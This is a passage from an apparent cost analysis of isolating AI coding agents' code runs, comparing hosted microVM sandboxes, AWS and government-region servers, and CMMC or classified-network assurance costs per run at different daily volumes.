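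The operator can fill most of these gaps by running the same microVMs in all five arrangements. The boundary around the code would then be equally strong in each, and the operator would be paying extra for the label and the protections that come with it.

### List prices

The service's 10,000 daily runs use about 1,667 sandbox-hours. That is 3,333 hours of virtual processor time and 6,667 GiB-hours of memory.

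Several companies rent ready-made sandboxes. E2B, which uses Firecracker microVMs, charges for the processors and memory a sandbox reserves, whether or not the code uses them. Modal uses gVisor instead of microVMs. Northflank uses Kata Containers or gVisor depending on the underlying servers, so a buyer should ask which one it will get.

The price-comparison site Holori lists rates for M7i, a common AWS type of ordinary rented machine. *AWS m7i.8xlarge Price* gives the rate for one size, and *AWS m7i.48xlarge Price* covers the largest, which fills a whole server. Holori also lists M7i machines in AWS's eastern government region.

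| What the service rents | List price | Date of price | Compute cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northflank sandbox | $0.01667 per processor-hour and $0.00833 per GB-hour | May 2026 | 1.1 cents |
| E2B sandbox | $0.0504 per processor-hour and $0.0162 per GiB-hour | 13 October 2026 | 2.8 cents |
| Modal sandbox | $0.071 per processor-hour and $0.024 per GiB-hour | 4 December 2026 | 4.0 cents at full use |
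| Ordinary AWS machine | $1.6128 an hour for 32 processors | 16 July 2026 | 1.7 cents |
| Whole AWS server | $9.6768 an hour for 192 processors | 17 April 2026 | 1.7 cents if always full |
| Dedicated AWS machines | The ordinary price plus $2 an hour per region | Undated | 2.2 cents |
| AWS government region | $0.127 an hour for 2 processors | 15 January 2026 | 2.1 cents |

The dedicated figure assumes that AWS charges its ordinary hourly rate for the machines themselves.

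Modal has the highest price in the table, but it bills for what the code uses, above a small minimum. A run with 1 GiB of memory and the average processor use that Zheng and colleagues measured would cost only about 0.7 cents.

E2B and AWS charge the same for a processor, but AWS includes memory in that price. E2B would cost the service $276 a day, and ordinary AWS machines would cost $168 if the service paid for them only while code was running. It could do this by renting a separate two-processor AWS machine for each run. AWS's hypervisor would then separate the customers, at about the same computing cost as microVMs on a full server. The service would also pay for the time each machine takes to start.

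The M7i machine costs 26% more in AWS's government region than in its main eastern region. The difference is smaller for other types. A set of common machines costs an average of 10% more in the western government region than in AWS's cheapest region, according to CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)*, and 17.8% more in the eastern government region, according to CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)*. Google adds 20% for its premium compliance tier, which includes the controls for US tax data, according to Google Cloud's *Data Boundary for IRS Publication 1075*.

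A long commitment changes the price more than choosing a government machine does. With a three-year commitment, the government machine costs $0.0576 an hour, while two ordinary processors cost $0.1008 on demand. The service would have to pay for the committed machine even when it had no work.

AWS's fee of $2 an hour for dedicated hardware adds about half a cent to each run at 10,000 runs a day. Google charged 10% extra for dedicated servers when it introduced them, according to Sverdlik's *Google Cloud Launches Single-Tenant Servers in Beta* (2018), and it still charges a premium. Unused capacity is the larger expense, since AWS customers pay for every second they hold a server, even an empty one (*Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts pricing*).

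### Adding the cost of approval

An assessment or certificate costs the same however many runs it covers, so its effect on the price of a run depends on volume:

**Cost per run = compute cost per run + (fixed assurance cost ÷ number of runs over the assurance's lifetime)**

For example, a $100,000 certificate that lasts three years adds 0.9 cents to the cost of each run at 10,000 runs a day, or about 11 million runs in total. At 100 runs a day, or 109,500 in total, it adds 91 cents to each.

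The next table applies the formula to the CMMC estimates, with government-region computing at 2.1 cents a run. The first two rows are for comparison and include no government assurance. The E2B row includes its $150 monthly fee, and the dedicated row uses the price of the largest M7i machine.

| Arrangement | 100 runs a day | 1,000 runs a day | 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B microVMs | 8 cents | 3.3 cents | 2.8 cents |
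| One whole server, kept all day | $2.32 | 23 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Level 2, self-assessed ($37,196 over three years) | 36 cents | 5.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Level 2, privately assessed ($104,670) | 98 cents | 12 cents | 3.1 cents |
| Level 2, including repairs (up to $594,000) | $5.45 | 56 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Levels 2 and 3, small company ($4.29 million) | $39 | $3.94 | 41 cents |
| Level 3, larger company ($33.4 million, without Level 2) | $305 | $31 | $3.07 |

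At 10,000 runs a day, a privately assessed Level 2 system costs slightly more per run than a commercial microVM with no government approval. The assessment costs as much as the computing at about 4,500 runs a day, and more than the computing below that.

The suspension of private assessments matters most to small users. By the Department of Defense's estimates, a small company saves about $67,000 over three years by assessing itself. The saving is 62 cents a run at 100 runs a day and 0.6 cents a run at 10,000 runs a day.

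These figures include the whole cost of assurance in the cost of the sandbox. That is fair if a company seeks certification only to use an agent. A contractor that already needs Level 2 for its drawings and email should count only the extra work of adding the sandbox to its assessment. The department's estimates also assume that a company passes first time, so a failed assessment would raise the cost.

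For a classified network, the formula can show only the scale of the cost, because the facility has no official public price. Each $1 million spent on a room that lasts ten years adds 2.7 cents per run at 10,000 runs a day, or $2.74 per run at 100 runs a day. Guards, cleared staff and transfer equipment cost extra.

### Costs that no invoice shows

**Delay.** A company gets no value from an agent while it waits for approval. Suppose each run saves 15 minutes of a computer specialist's time, worth about $21.56 at the hourly rate the department uses in its estimates. Authorising a contractor's classified system takes 64 days on average. Spread over three years of use, that delay costs about $1.26 per run, or 6% of the run's value.

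This cost per run is no lower for a busier company, because it loses more runs while it waits. If the company also needs a new facility, a wait of 14 to 20 months costs 12–17% of the value of each run, even when spread over ten years of use. Before the suspension, Level 3 also involved a wait, because the government normally scheduled assessments three to six months ahead.

The coding service can empty and update a host in little more than 10 minutes once a patch is available, while the rules for a classified network allow 30 days. At 10,000 runs a day, 300,000 runs could take place before the update. If one run in 100,000 contained code able to exploit the flaw, the expected number of such runs would be three. At 100 runs a day it would be 0.03, so higher volume increases this risk even though it lowers the cost of certification per run.

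Government cloud regions have a milder problem, which is that they offer fewer types of machine to switch to if a processor turns out to leak data. AWS's eastern government region offers only 561 of the company's 1,424 types. The western region offers 772, and gained M8i machines, which use Intel's Xeon 6 processors, in April 2026, according to AWS (2026). A customer who wants AWS's formally verified hypervisor should check that the region offers Graviton5 machines before moving there.

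**Missing packages.** Suppose a specialist takes two hours to check one package and carry it onto a classified network. At the department's rate of $86.24 an hour, that costs $172. Five packages a week would add $1.23 to each run at 100 runs a day, or about 1.2 cents at 10,000 runs a day.

An agent that can't get a package may fail the task, and a person then has to do it. If that takes the specialist 15 minutes, one extra failure in every 100 runs adds an average of 22 cents per run. That is about seven times the total cost of a run on the privately assessed Level 2 system at 10,000 runs a day. A builder who wants to save money should therefore make sure the package cache is well stocked before looking for cheaper servers.

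These hidden costs depend on the assumptions about staff time. If a run saves only one minute of work, the 64-day delay costs about 8 cents a run instead of $1.26, which is still more than the computing costs.

### Where the best choice changes

For ordinary private code, the choice is between hosted microVMs and microVMs the service runs itself. A whole M7i server costs $232 a day and has 96 physical cores, enough for 94 runs with a core each and two cores for the host. Hosted microVMs from E2B cost less below about 8,200 runs a day. If the service's own server also needs an hour of a specialist's time every day, the break-even point rises to about 11,400 runs a day, which is above the service's current volume.

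Uneven demand favours hosting even more. The service would need four of these servers to handle 350 runs at busy times. Keeping them running would cost $929 a day, or 9.3 cents a run. E2B's standard paid plan allows 100 sandboxes at once and can expand to 1,100 for an extra charge. At Northflank's rates, a hosted sandbox costs less than an on-demand AWS server even when the server is full.

The coding service should therefore start with hosted microVMs, if the supplier meets its guarantees and the service's customers accept another company handling their code. It could later buy servers for its steady work and keep hosted sandboxes for busy periods. A three-year commitment would make that change worthwhile sooner. Holori's *AWS m6i.large Price* shows a 55% saving from such a commitment on a similar machine.

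Customers whose code contains secrets that stay valuable for years may want their own server. The cost per run then depends on each customer's volume, not the service's total. For a customer with 100 runs a day, a server kept running all day costs $2.32 a run. If the customer can wait and have all 100 runs done within one hour, the cost falls to about 10 cents a run. If 100 such customers each wanted a server running all day, the service would pay more than $23,000 a day for work that one well-filled server could handle.

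For CUI, the best choice depends on whether the contractor already has the certification it needs:

| Contractor's position | 100 runs a day | 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Already meets Level 2 | Add microVMs to the existing enclave | The same, with more servers |
| Doesn't yet meet Level 2 and has work without CUI | Use the agent only on that work, on a separate network | Seek certification if the agent would be useful on CUI too |
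| Needs Level 3 for its contract | Keep the agent out of the Level 3 system unless each run is worth more than about $39, or the company must pay for Level 3 anyway | Use the enclave if each run is worth more than about 41 cents |

An authorised coding service can help small contractors by spreading the cost of approval across all its customers. If FedRAMP authorisation cost the service $1 million and lasted three years, it would add about 9 cents to each run at 10,000 runs a day. A contractor still needs its own Level 2 status to handle CUI, but it wouldn't have to build and defend a separate sandbox.

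Secret data has to be processed on a system the government has authorised for it, whatever the price. The parts maker can still decide how much work to send there. If it develops the charting script on invented data outside the classified network, most runs avoid the delays and missing packages. Only the finished script has to go inside, where staff can review it and run it in a new microVM with the real test results.

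Server prices could also rise. Sayer (2026), in *Grand prix*, reported that the French provider OVHcloud was raising some prices by up to 87% because components had become more expensive. In January, AWS said it was still committed to not raising its on-demand prices, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. An 87% rise would take an ordinary AWS run from 1.7 to 3.1 cents. A service with 10,000 runs a day would pay an extra $146 a day, but the rise would hardly affect a contractor with 100 runs a day, because its assessment costs almost a dollar a run.
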